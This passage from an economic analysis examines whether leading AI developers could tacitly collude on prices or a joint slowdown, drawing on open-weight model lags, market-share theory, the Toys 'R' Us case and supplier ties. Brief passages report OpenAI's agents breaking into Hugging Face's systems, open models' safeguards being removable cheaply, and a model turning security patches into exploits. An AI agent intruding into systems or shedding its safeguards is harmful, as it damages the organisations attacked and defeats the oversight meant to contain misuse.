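| Open model at $6 | $15 | $21 | $13 |
| Open model at $0.28 | $15 | $15.28 | $7.28 |
| Open model at $6, half as far behind | $7.50 | $13.50 | $5.50 |
| Open model at $6, fully caught up | $0 | $6 | None |

Competition between the leaders would bring the price down towards $8, and successful collusion would keep it near the limit. With an open model at $6, collusion can therefore gain them at most $13 a task, compared with $107 if they had the market to themselves.

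Δ varies between customers. If it were spread evenly between $0 and $30, colluding leaders would earn most by charging $22 and leaving just over half of the customers to the open model. This split resembles the OpenRouter figures, in which open models supply most of the tokens and closed ones probably take most of the money. If every customer's Δ then halved, the leaders' best price would fall to $14.50 and their total profit would fall by 57 per cent.

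AISI's prices also show that Δ includes more than ability. Opus 4.5 did about as well as V4-Pro on the narrow cyber tasks, so a customer who cared only about those tasks would be unlikely to pay 45 times as much for Opus. Some customers may prefer Anthropic's support or familiar tools, or may not trust a Chinese developer. A government can therefore raise Δ by making Chinese models riskier to use, even if the leaders' models don't improve.

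### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch allowed for measurement error by counting an open model as equal if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled results. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher lengthened the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

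The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also had no scores for models that the leading companies had finished but not released.

AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. It also ran each model ten times through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used few such networks. It had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

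The narrowing may not have lasted. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skill. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

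A lag in months is only a rough guide to Δ. A model six months behind the leader may handle routine customer support equally well, making Δ close to zero for that task, but fail completely at the hardest programming. Goldstein and Salib make the same distinction when they argue that the leaders can charge monopoly prices only for work that no open-weight model can do.

### Why a slowdown gives leaders a motive to restrain outsiders

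If the leaders slow down together and the fringe does not, Δ shrinks. On Epoch's stricter comparison, open developers need six months to make up 8 points, or about 1.3 points a month. If the leaders stopped improving their models for three months while open developers kept up that pace, the gap would halve to 4 points. Assuming customers value each point equally, Δ would fall from $15 to $7.50 and the leaders' highest possible margin from $13 to $5.50. If the leaders instead halved their speed, the same decline would take six months.

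The fringe might slow down as well, because it learns partly from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In its July 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If that is right, a pause would shrink the leaders' lead without eliminating it, and they could protect that lead by slowing the fringe too.

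No joint slowdown has yet lasted long enough to test this directly, but an indirect test is whether the companies that favour slowing down also want to restrain the fringe. According to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to leave safety to each company, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, saw no need for new rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* presents the split as one between developers of closed models and supporters of open ones. It also reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the demands an attempt to "contain" China.

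Of the two leaders, Anthropic fits the prediction better. It has urged the US government to tighten controls on chips and to stop industrial-scale distillation. In a separate paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that doing both could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the US and its allies. That would be at least twice the present lead and would raise Δ accordingly. But this lobbying is poor evidence of collusion, because Anthropic published its position on open weights two months before the call to slow down, and a single leader would gain from a weaker fringe even without a pact.

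OpenAI fits less well with the idea that the leaders are campaigning together against the fringe. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at first, but TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI signed later. Two leaders campaigning together would be unlikely to take different sides in public. However, the letter objects only to "premature restrictions", so OpenAI could still support restrictions later.

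### The dispute over restricting open models

Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wants developers of sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, to test them for safety. That rule would mainly affect dangerous models, which is consistent with a concern for safety. Limits on chips and distillation would also hold back low-cost models that pose no danger, which suits both Anthropic's safety aims and its profits.

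The safety case against open-weight models is that nobody can recall published weights. AISI explains that developers of closed models can monitor their users, ban some of them and withdraw the model, while developers of open models permanently give up these options. In an October test listed by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, claims that users can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. It also cites reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model in breaches of several large South Korean banks.

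Defenders of open models argue that the models also help victims of attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems this summer. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. AISI adds that open models let customers keep their data private and let researchers study how models work.

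The signatories of the July letter also warned that restricting open-weight models would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They have commercial interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power.

The two committees want to remove Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want an American alternative, which Uren supports, though he finds the report vague about the security risks and thinks any AI system might pose them. An American open-weight model at a similar price would keep c low for customers who lost access to the Chinese ones. A ban without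 a replacement would let the leaders charge those customers more.

The US government has done less than either side's arguments might suggest. It considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models, and the Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed none of them over distillation by mid-October. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a plan to make companies publish which Chinese models they use. Disclosure would not change the models' prices, but it would make some customers embarrassed to choose them.

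### What could remove the fringe

Rising training costs could reduce the number of fringe competitors. Companies that publish their weights have little to sell, because any cloud provider can run the same model and undercut them. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state funds and subsidised computing. If Beijing withdrew this support, some would have to raise their prices or stop training new models.

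Low-cost entrants could also run short of chips. Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips, because its own chip production is limited. Some Chinese companies use American chips remotely, in South-East Asian data centres. Tighter US rules on lending computing capacity are meant to limit this, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The estimate for Kimi K2.5 suggests that followers can manage with far less computing power than leaders, so tighter controls may leave followers further behind without driving them out of the market.

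China might itself stop the release of open weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October that would restrict exports of models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models ranked in the world's top ten. Foreign customers could still use these models through an API, but they would have to buy from a few Chinese developers instead of any cloud provider that chose to run the weights. With so few sellers, it would be easier to raise prices. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only about a seventeenth of the computing threshold, but a successor good enough to constrain the leaders might well rank in the top ten.

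Companies can also keep their best models closed without being told to. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although both companies became known partly for their open models. Others publish the weights and charge for some uses. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which would raise c for the customers who spend most.

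In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. The leaders can act against such distillation on their own. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users in October from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because doing so had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Such measures could considerably widen the gap between the leaders and the fringe if distillation accounts for much of the fringe's progress, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributes.

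An incumbent can also buy a rival before it becomes a serious threat. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has bought Anysphere, whose coding model competes with those of the leading developers. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives it the main platform for distributing open models, though Nvidia has reason to keep them spreading. Buying every small rival would be expensive, because generous offers would encourage others to enter the market in the hope of being bought.

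None of these measures would remove the models that customers already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If open releases stopped today, the existing models would still limit prices for the work they can do. But the leaders, gaining 1.3 points a month, would double their advantage within six months and could charge more for any work the old models could not do.

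## Differences in mission, business model and cost

Low-cost outsiders limit how much the leading developers could gain by holding back. The leaders also differ in ways that make it harder for them to hold back at all. Anthropic sells little besides AI, Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged with SpaceX, is part of a rocket company.

### Unequal market shares

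The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n assumes that the firms divide the market equally. If firm i instead has a share s_i and could take the whole market by defecting, the same reasoning leads Ivaldi and colleagues to a separate condition for each firm:

δ ≥ 1 − s_i.

| Market share | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 43% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 18% |
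| 5% | 0.95 | 5% |

These four firms will keep holding back only if the smallest does, which requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.95. Four equal firms would need only 0.75. If the four together earn $100 million a quarter, the smallest earns $5 million a quarter by holding back. Defecting would earn it almost $100 million once, about as much as it would otherwise earn in five years. The leader would earn only about two quarters' worth of its usual profit by defecting.

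The larger firms could let the smallest have more customers. At a δ of 0.9, every firm needs at least 10 per cent of the market, so the leader might let its share fall from 50 to 45 per cent. But the leader would have to lose those customers on purpose, and firms that never talk would struggle to settle which of them should do so. The oil companies needed written quotas and customer transfers to arrange this.

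Ivaldi and colleagues add that unequal market shares are often a symptom of differences in cost or quality, which themselves hinder collusion. Firms that make the same product at the same cost have little reason to end up with very different shares.

### Cost, quality and capacity

Suppose that two developers' customers will pay up to $20 a month for a subscription, and that serving each customer costs one developer $5 a month and the other $8. In a price war, the developer with lower costs can charge just under $8, serve everyone and still make almost $3 per customer, while its rival earns nothing. Retaliation therefore hurts it less. In the model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, its critical discount factor, the minimum patience it needs to sustain collusion, rises from 0.5 to 0.625 if the two split the customers equally. If it had 56 per cent of the customers instead, the threshold would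 be 0.56 for both developers. If its rival's cost were above $12.50, it would earn more from a price war than from an equal split, so it would not collude on those terms however patient it was.

The developers may also disagree about which price to keep. When customers buy less at higher prices, a seller with low costs prefers a lower price than a seller with high costs does.

A better product has the same effect as a lower cost. If customers would pay $3 a month more for one model than for another, its developer is as hard to restrain as one whose costs are $3 a month lower. The lead in frontier models keeps changing, so the developer most tempted to defect would change too. The effect of differences in taste is harder to assess. A customer who likes Claude's manner is less likely to leave for a small discount, so a rival gains less by defecting. But if the rival's customers are also loyal,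 Anthropic finds it harder to punish the rival by luring them away.

Limited capacity can change which firm is hardest to restrain. The condition δ ≥ 1 − s_i assumes that a firm with 5 per cent of the market could suddenly serve all of it, but a small AI developer would run out of computing power long before that. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a result by Compte and others (2002) for industries where total capacity exceeds demand but the smaller firms together could not serve everyone. If the firms divide customers in proportion to capacity, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. For firms with 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of capacity, it is 0.5 instead of 0.95. The largest firm is then the hardest to restrain, because it can take the most customers and the others can do little to punish it.

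In AI, restraint on prices is therefore probably easier to sustain than the threshold of 0.95 implies. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing power in the third quarter, and a smaller developer that undercut it would soon have needed to pay extra too. This limit does not apply to research, because a small developer with a better idea could overtake the leaders without first serving their customers.

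### Mavericks

In merger policy, a maverick is a firm that discourages the others from colluding. Competition authorities may oppose a merger that would remove one, because the remaining firms could then find it easier to coordinate. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest defining a maverick more carefully, as a firm whose costs, capacity, product quality or patience differ so much from its rivals' that it would collude only on terms they could not accept.

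Suppose an impatient firm has two rivals, each with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8. Each rival needs at least 20 per cent of the market to keep colluding, which leaves up to 60 per cent for the impatient firm. With that share, the impatient firm will also collude if its own δ is at least 0.4. If the rivals' δ were 0.7, they could leave it only 40 per cent, and it would need a δ of at least 0.6. Patient firms can therefore keep an impatient one colluding by giving it a larger share, but only if they are patient enough to accept small shares themselves.

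Ivaldi and colleagues also ask whether a firm's reasons for being a maverick will last. A developer that wants rapid growth before going public might undercut its rivals for a year and then stop. OpenAI could be in this position. It plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut prices and offered discounts this year, though it may simply have wanted to win back customers from Anthropic.

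### What the developers want and how they earn

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, identifies the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Under its 2021 charter, that purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI has a similar stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises an August essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued for spreading the power and benefits of AI widely instead of leaving them to a few companies, institutions or governments.

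The table compares five American developers and two Chinese ones.

| Developer | Legal form and control | Main income | Computing power | Outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; founders hold 50.1% of most votes | AI services | Mostly rented | Raised $81 billion by listing in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | AI services | Mostly rented | Makes losses; plans to list in 2027 |
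| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Advertising | Own chips and cloud | Seeking more for data centres |
| Meta | Listed company that Zuckerberg controls | Advertising | Own data centres | Seeking more for data centres |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company that Musk controls | SpaceX's rockets, satellites and data centres | Own data centres, some rented out | SpaceX raised $86 billion by listing in June 2026 |
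| Moonshot | Chinese start-up | AI services | Limited by US chip controls | Depends on investors |
| Alibaba | Listed Chinese company | Online retail and cloud | Own cloud, limited by US chip controls | Can draw on its other businesses |

If Meta earned $3 a month in advertising from each person who used its AI, serving that person would in effect cost it $3 less a month, as in the example of the two developers. Google and Meta therefore have a reason to prefer lower AI prices than Anthropic and OpenAI do. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Moonshot already charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

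A pause in development would also cost some companies more than others. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic stopped releasing models while its rivals continued, it could lose much of its income within a year, while Google and Meta would still have their advertising revenue.

Anthropic's mission might nevertheless lead it to slow down alone. On the day it listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors. But thezvi concludes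 from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Amodei's promise is compatible with that conclusion if Anthropic would delay a model it considered unsafe, as it says it has done, but would not slow its research as a whole while others pressed on.

The company's ownership gives it some room to keep such a promise. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Outside shareholders who wanted faster releases could therefore complain or sell their shares, but could not outvote the founders.

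A safety mission could also make tacit restraint on development less stable. If a developer believes racing is dangerous, its rivals may doubt that it would start racing again to punish a defection.

### Meta's dissent and SpaceXAI's lawsuits

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg declined to support the idea. Mathur reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for the others. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to do the same. Zuckerberg argued that people would avoid AI agents that ignored their instructions, and that companies were liable for any harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*.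 He was still arguing against an industry-wide slowdown later that month, as The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported.

If Meta delayed Muse for the reasons Zuckerberg gave, it was not colluding, even tacitly, because those reasons did not include fear of retaliation. His refusal hinders a joint slowdown more than it would hinder restraint on prices, because Meta may be able to overtake developers that pause. But he said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. If so, Meta is less of a threat to rivals that slow down, but they cannot easily check how it divides its computing power.

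Meta's business model does not explain its position, since advertising would support it through a pause and should make a slowdown easier for it to accept than for Anthropic. A better explanation may be that Meta is behind, and a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage. But Google and SpaceXAI were not in the lead either, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei.

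Zuckerberg may also have had legal reasons to reject a joint slowdown in public. Three days after his post, paying subscribers sued over the alleged slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) does not list Meta among the defendants. A company that privately intended to hold back would have the same legal reasons, so his statement is only moderate evidence that Meta would compete hard.

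SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from its co-defendants and take the claims against it to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed, as Koenig (2026) reported in October. The judge refused the request (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The attempt is weak evidence of a split, because companies often invoke arbitration when consumers sue them.

SpaceXAI's antitrust suit over Apple's use of ChatGPT in its devices is better evidence of hostility. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that SpaceXAI has settled with Apple but is still pursuing OpenAI. Such suits are costly and can force both sides to hand over internal documents, which colluding firms would want to avoid. But Musk was willing to support slower development in public, so hostility in one area does not rule out restraint in another.

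### What makes the developers more alike

Public listings are making the companies' finances more visible. Alphabet and Meta have published quarterly accounts for years, and SpaceX and Anthropic must now do so too. Rivals could learn from Anthropic's prospectus, for example, how much it must pay for computing power even if it loses customers. However, quarterly accounts come out too late for rivals to spot a discount while it is being offered, and they combine many products in one figure.

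Shareholders may also push the companies towards similar goals. Investors who expect steady profits will dislike price wars, and some own shares in several developers. But a company that has to report growth every quarter may become less patient, which makes defection more attractive.

Their products could also become more similar. Anthropic told investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. If they do, developers will find it easier to compare prices and notice a cut. But customers will also switch more readily for a small discount, so a developer that undercuts the others will gain more.

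Developers may also understand one another better because their staff have worked together. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Former colleagues may be better at guessing what a price change or a delayed release means, which could reduce the misunderstandings that Farrell describes. But Anthropic's founders left over safety concerns, so developers that know each other well may still have different aims.

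### Contact across many markets

Two firms that compete in several markets can punish a defection in one by competing harder in another. The classic analysis is by Bernheim and Whinston (1990). Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of two firms that have one market to themselves and share an equally profitable one with a third firm. Three equal firms would need a δ of at least 0.67 to hold back in the shared market. If the two firms would stop holding back in both markets after any defection, a δ of 0.6 is enough.

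At a δ of 0.62, for example, the third firm needs 38 per cent of the shared market, and the other two take 31 per cent each. That share alone would not keep them from defecting. But a firm that defected would also lose its half of the other market, where restraint is easier to sustain, and this extra loss is enough to deter it.

Contact across markets makes collusion easier to sustain only if the markets differ. In two identical markets, a defector would cheat in both at once, which doubles both the gain and the punishment and leaves the threshold for collusion unchanged. Contact across markets can also offset differences between firms. If one firm is stronger in programming tools and the other in consumer subscriptions, each can retaliate in the market where the other earns most.

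AI developers meet in many markets besides models. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. That monthly payment is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX also appears to be one of Anthropic's largest customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

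If Anthropic undercut SpaceXAI's models on price, SpaceX could respond by buying less from Anthropic or by refusing to renew the agreements that supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic could threaten to rent elsewhere, which would leave SpaceXAI looking for new tenants. But the rental agreements run into 2029, so unless their terms allow an earlier exit, neither company could use them to respond to a price cut for years. Buying less from Anthropic may be a more immediate threat, provided SpaceX can find another model that does the same work.

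## Chip makers and cloud providers as channels of coordination

SpaceX is one of several companies that deal with more than one AI developer. Such a company could help developers hold back from competing even if they never contacted each other. In hub-and-spoke coordination, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier, customer or investor (the hub).

### How Toys "R" Us kept toys out of the discount clubs

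Around 1990, the American retailer Toys "R" Us felt threatened by warehouse clubs such as Costco, which marked toys up by about 9 per cent, compared with its own mark-up of about 30 per cent. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wood, 2000), the retailer bought about 30 per cent of the large toy makers' output, so they could not easily refuse it. From 1992, its executives met the makers one at a time and asked them to sell the clubs only special packs that shoppers could not compare with ordinary toys.

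The makers were reluctant, because the clubs were growing fast and any maker that gave them up alone would lose sales to the others. Toys "R" Us therefore told each maker that it was also talking to the others, and passed on the message "I'll stop if they stop". At least seven makers agreed, and the retailer then handled complaints about any that broke the agreement. Costco's toy sales had risen by 51 per cent between 1991 and 1993, but then fell by 1.6 per cent while its total sales grew by 19.5 per cent.

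The retailer had clearly made separate agreements with about ten makers. It was harder for the FTC to show that the makers had probably also agreed among themselves. The FTC pointed out that they had abruptly given up a profitable outlet when they wanted to depend less on Toys "R" Us. It also had testimony from executives that each maker had agreed because its competitors would do the same. Wood accepted that some evidence supported the retailer's explanation, that each maker had only wanted to keep its largest customer happy, but upheld the FTC's decision. FTC commissioner Orson Swindle had preferred the retailer's explanation. In *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he found little evidence that the makers had developed a scheme among themselves.

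This was explicit collusion, because Toys "R" Us relayed the makers' promises to one another. A hub could also support tacit collusion without relaying messages, if its position made defection easier to notice or less profitable.

### Who owns and supplies whom

Nvidia has the widest reach of the possible hubs in AI. Its investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026) reports that the unlisted part had almost tripled since January, to $65.5 billion, and that Nvidia has backed start-ups including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, which it would have to pay if OpenAI could not. Its purchase of Hugging Face should close in 2027 and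 will give it more information about demand for open-weight models.

The table lists the other main links. It draws on the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), NVIDIA (2025), Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, the aicentral blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*, and an article by Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study and owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

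| Company | Stakes in developers | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Chips, with at least 10 gigawatts planned for OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic (November 2025) |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, after investing $13.75 billion by late 2024; with Nvidia, planned to put up to $15 billion into Anthropic (November 2025) | Cloud computing, including $30 billion that Anthropic has committed to buy |
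| Amazon | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by November 2024; has since agreed to invest billions in OpenAI | Cloud computing and its own chips; resells Claude |
| Google | $2.55 billion invested in Anthropic by January 2025 | Cloud computing and its own chips; resells Claude |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | Computing power for Anthropic |

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon each own, or have agreed to buy, a stake in both leading developers. The FTC found that the developers committed to spend a large part of the cloud providers' investments on those providers' own cloud services.

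The investments have grown since the FTC's study. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales went through their cloud platforms, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) adds that both companies compete with Anthropic.

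### What a supplier can see

A developer that plans a large training run has to reserve computing power in advance, and the supplier sees the order. The FTC found that at least one cloud provider could also see its partner's weekly revenue. One provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for what AI companies would need over several years. Some partners also placed engineers in each other's teams.

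Early warning from suppliers could help developers keep a tacit agreement to slow down. In the earlier example of four developers, restraint held if they responded to a defection within two quarters and failed if they took three. Suppose rivals would normally discover a secret training run only when the new model came out nine months later. If they learned of it from a supplier after three months, they could respond in time to make the run unprofitable, as long as the defector stood to gain no more from it than from an ordinary price cut.

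But the supplier's knowledge helps other developers only if it reaches them. A supplier that passed on one developer's plans to secure another's restraint would be doing what Toys "R" Us did. Google and SpaceX develop models themselves, so they can use what they learn as suppliers directly. If Anthropic suddenly booked much more capacity from one of them, the supplier could respond by speeding up its own research. But the order could mean either that Anthropic was training a new model or that it was serving more customers, since the same chips can be used for both.

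Prices are easier to interpret. Reuters reports that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. In Stigler's model, sellers had only a small chance of hearing about any one secret discount, but a cloud provider that resells a model and collects the customer's payment knows about a discount at once. Anthropic could keep the discount from the cloud provider by offering it to customers who buy directly from Anthropic.

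### Who gets the chips

When chips are scarce, suppliers decide which developers can grow. In documents the FTC examined, one cloud provider complained that a few large customers were hoarding scarce chips, and one wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. Capacity was still tight in 2026, when Anthropic paid extra for short-term supply.

A shortage of chips makes defection less profitable. In the earlier example of four unequal firms, the smallest earned $5 million a quarter by holding back and needed a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.95 to keep doing so. If its suppliers can provide only enough for it to double its capacity, defecting earns it at most $10 million instead of almost $100 million. It then does at least as well by holding back if 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, so δ only has to be at least 0.5. The calculation assumes that the other three firms have enough spare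 capacity to wipe out its profit after it defects. If they are short of chips too, they can punish it less.

A supplier could deliberately delay orders from any developer that competed harder than the others. Jing argues that Nvidia has a reason to favour the developers it part-owns, although she says there is no public evidence that it has done so. Such favouritism could weaken one developer without leading the others to hold back, so it would not in itself be coordination. To coordinate the developers, Nvidia would have to make supply depend on how hard each one competed.

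A developer that lost its supply would find it hard to sue. Jing explains that since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), American courts have been reluctant to make a monopolist supply anyone. The developer would have to show that the supplier had given up profitable sales only to harm competition, which would be difficult while every chip had another buyer.

### Shares in several rivals

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing firms. Such investors care about the firms' combined profit, which a price war reduces. Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and gains $6 million while Anthropic loses $10 million. An investor with 10 per cent of each company loses $400,000, whereas one with shares only in OpenAI gains.

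Unequal stakes change the result. On these figures, Microsoft would gain $1.62 million from its 27 per cent of OpenAI if OpenAI competed, so it would lose overall only if it owned more than 16.2 per cent of Anthropic. Its stake was probably far smaller, because even if Microsoft had invested the whole $15 billion, it would have owned about 8 per cent at the $183 billion valuation that Investor.bg reports. Microsoft would therefore want OpenAI to compete. It would lose if Anthropic cut prices and took OpenAI's customers, but it has little power to prevent this because Anthropic's founders control most of the votes.

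A company that competes with a developer it part-owns does not need such influence, because it can compete less hard itself. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for Claude through Google's cloud. Google keeps about $16 as a fee. If it also makes $15 by supplying the computing power and $2 through its Anthropic shares, it earns $33 from this customer. If Google persuaded the customer to switch to its own model, Gemini, and made $40 instead, it would gain only $7. In this example, fees and computing power account for $31 of the $33, so selling the shares would barely change Google's incentive. Jing makes a similar point about SpaceX, which may be less keen to take customers from Anthropic while Anthropic is paying it for computing power.

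The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same investment funds. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that common ownership had raised American fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) disputed this, finding that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. Critics also ask how a fund with a few per cent of the votes would get managers to raise fares. The airline studies are a poor guide to AI whichever side is right, because investment funds do not supply airlines or compete with them.

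### Matching contract terms

A supplier can also weaken competition by asking several developers for the same terms. The FTC quotes a cloud provider that sought "parity" with its partner's other sales channels on release dates, features and prices. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from launching a model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

A price-parity clause makes discounts more expensive. Anthropic sold about $2.4 billion directly in 2025 and $2.2 billion through Amazon and Google. A 10 per cent discount on its direct sales would have cost it about $240 million, or about $460 million if it had been obliged to give the cloud platforms' customers the same discount. A developer bound by such a clause has less reason to cut prices. If its rivals were bound too, they would all have less reason to do so, even without an agreement between them.

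Developers that rent the same chips at similar rates will have similar costs, which makes it easier for them to settle on the same price, but their large spending commitments push them to compete for customers. Developers have also resisted their suppliers' terms. Jing reports that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over how much it had to spend on Microsoft's cloud and later signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

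### Why a supplier may prefer a race

Toys "R" Us gained from the boycott because the clubs were its competitors. Nvidia has more to lose if AI developers hold back. Its data centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and its gross margin was about 75 per cent. If a joint slowdown cut those sales by a tenth, Nvidia would lose about $8 billion in gross profit each quarter. To make up for this, the total value of its investments would have to rise by an extra 7 per cent every quarter.

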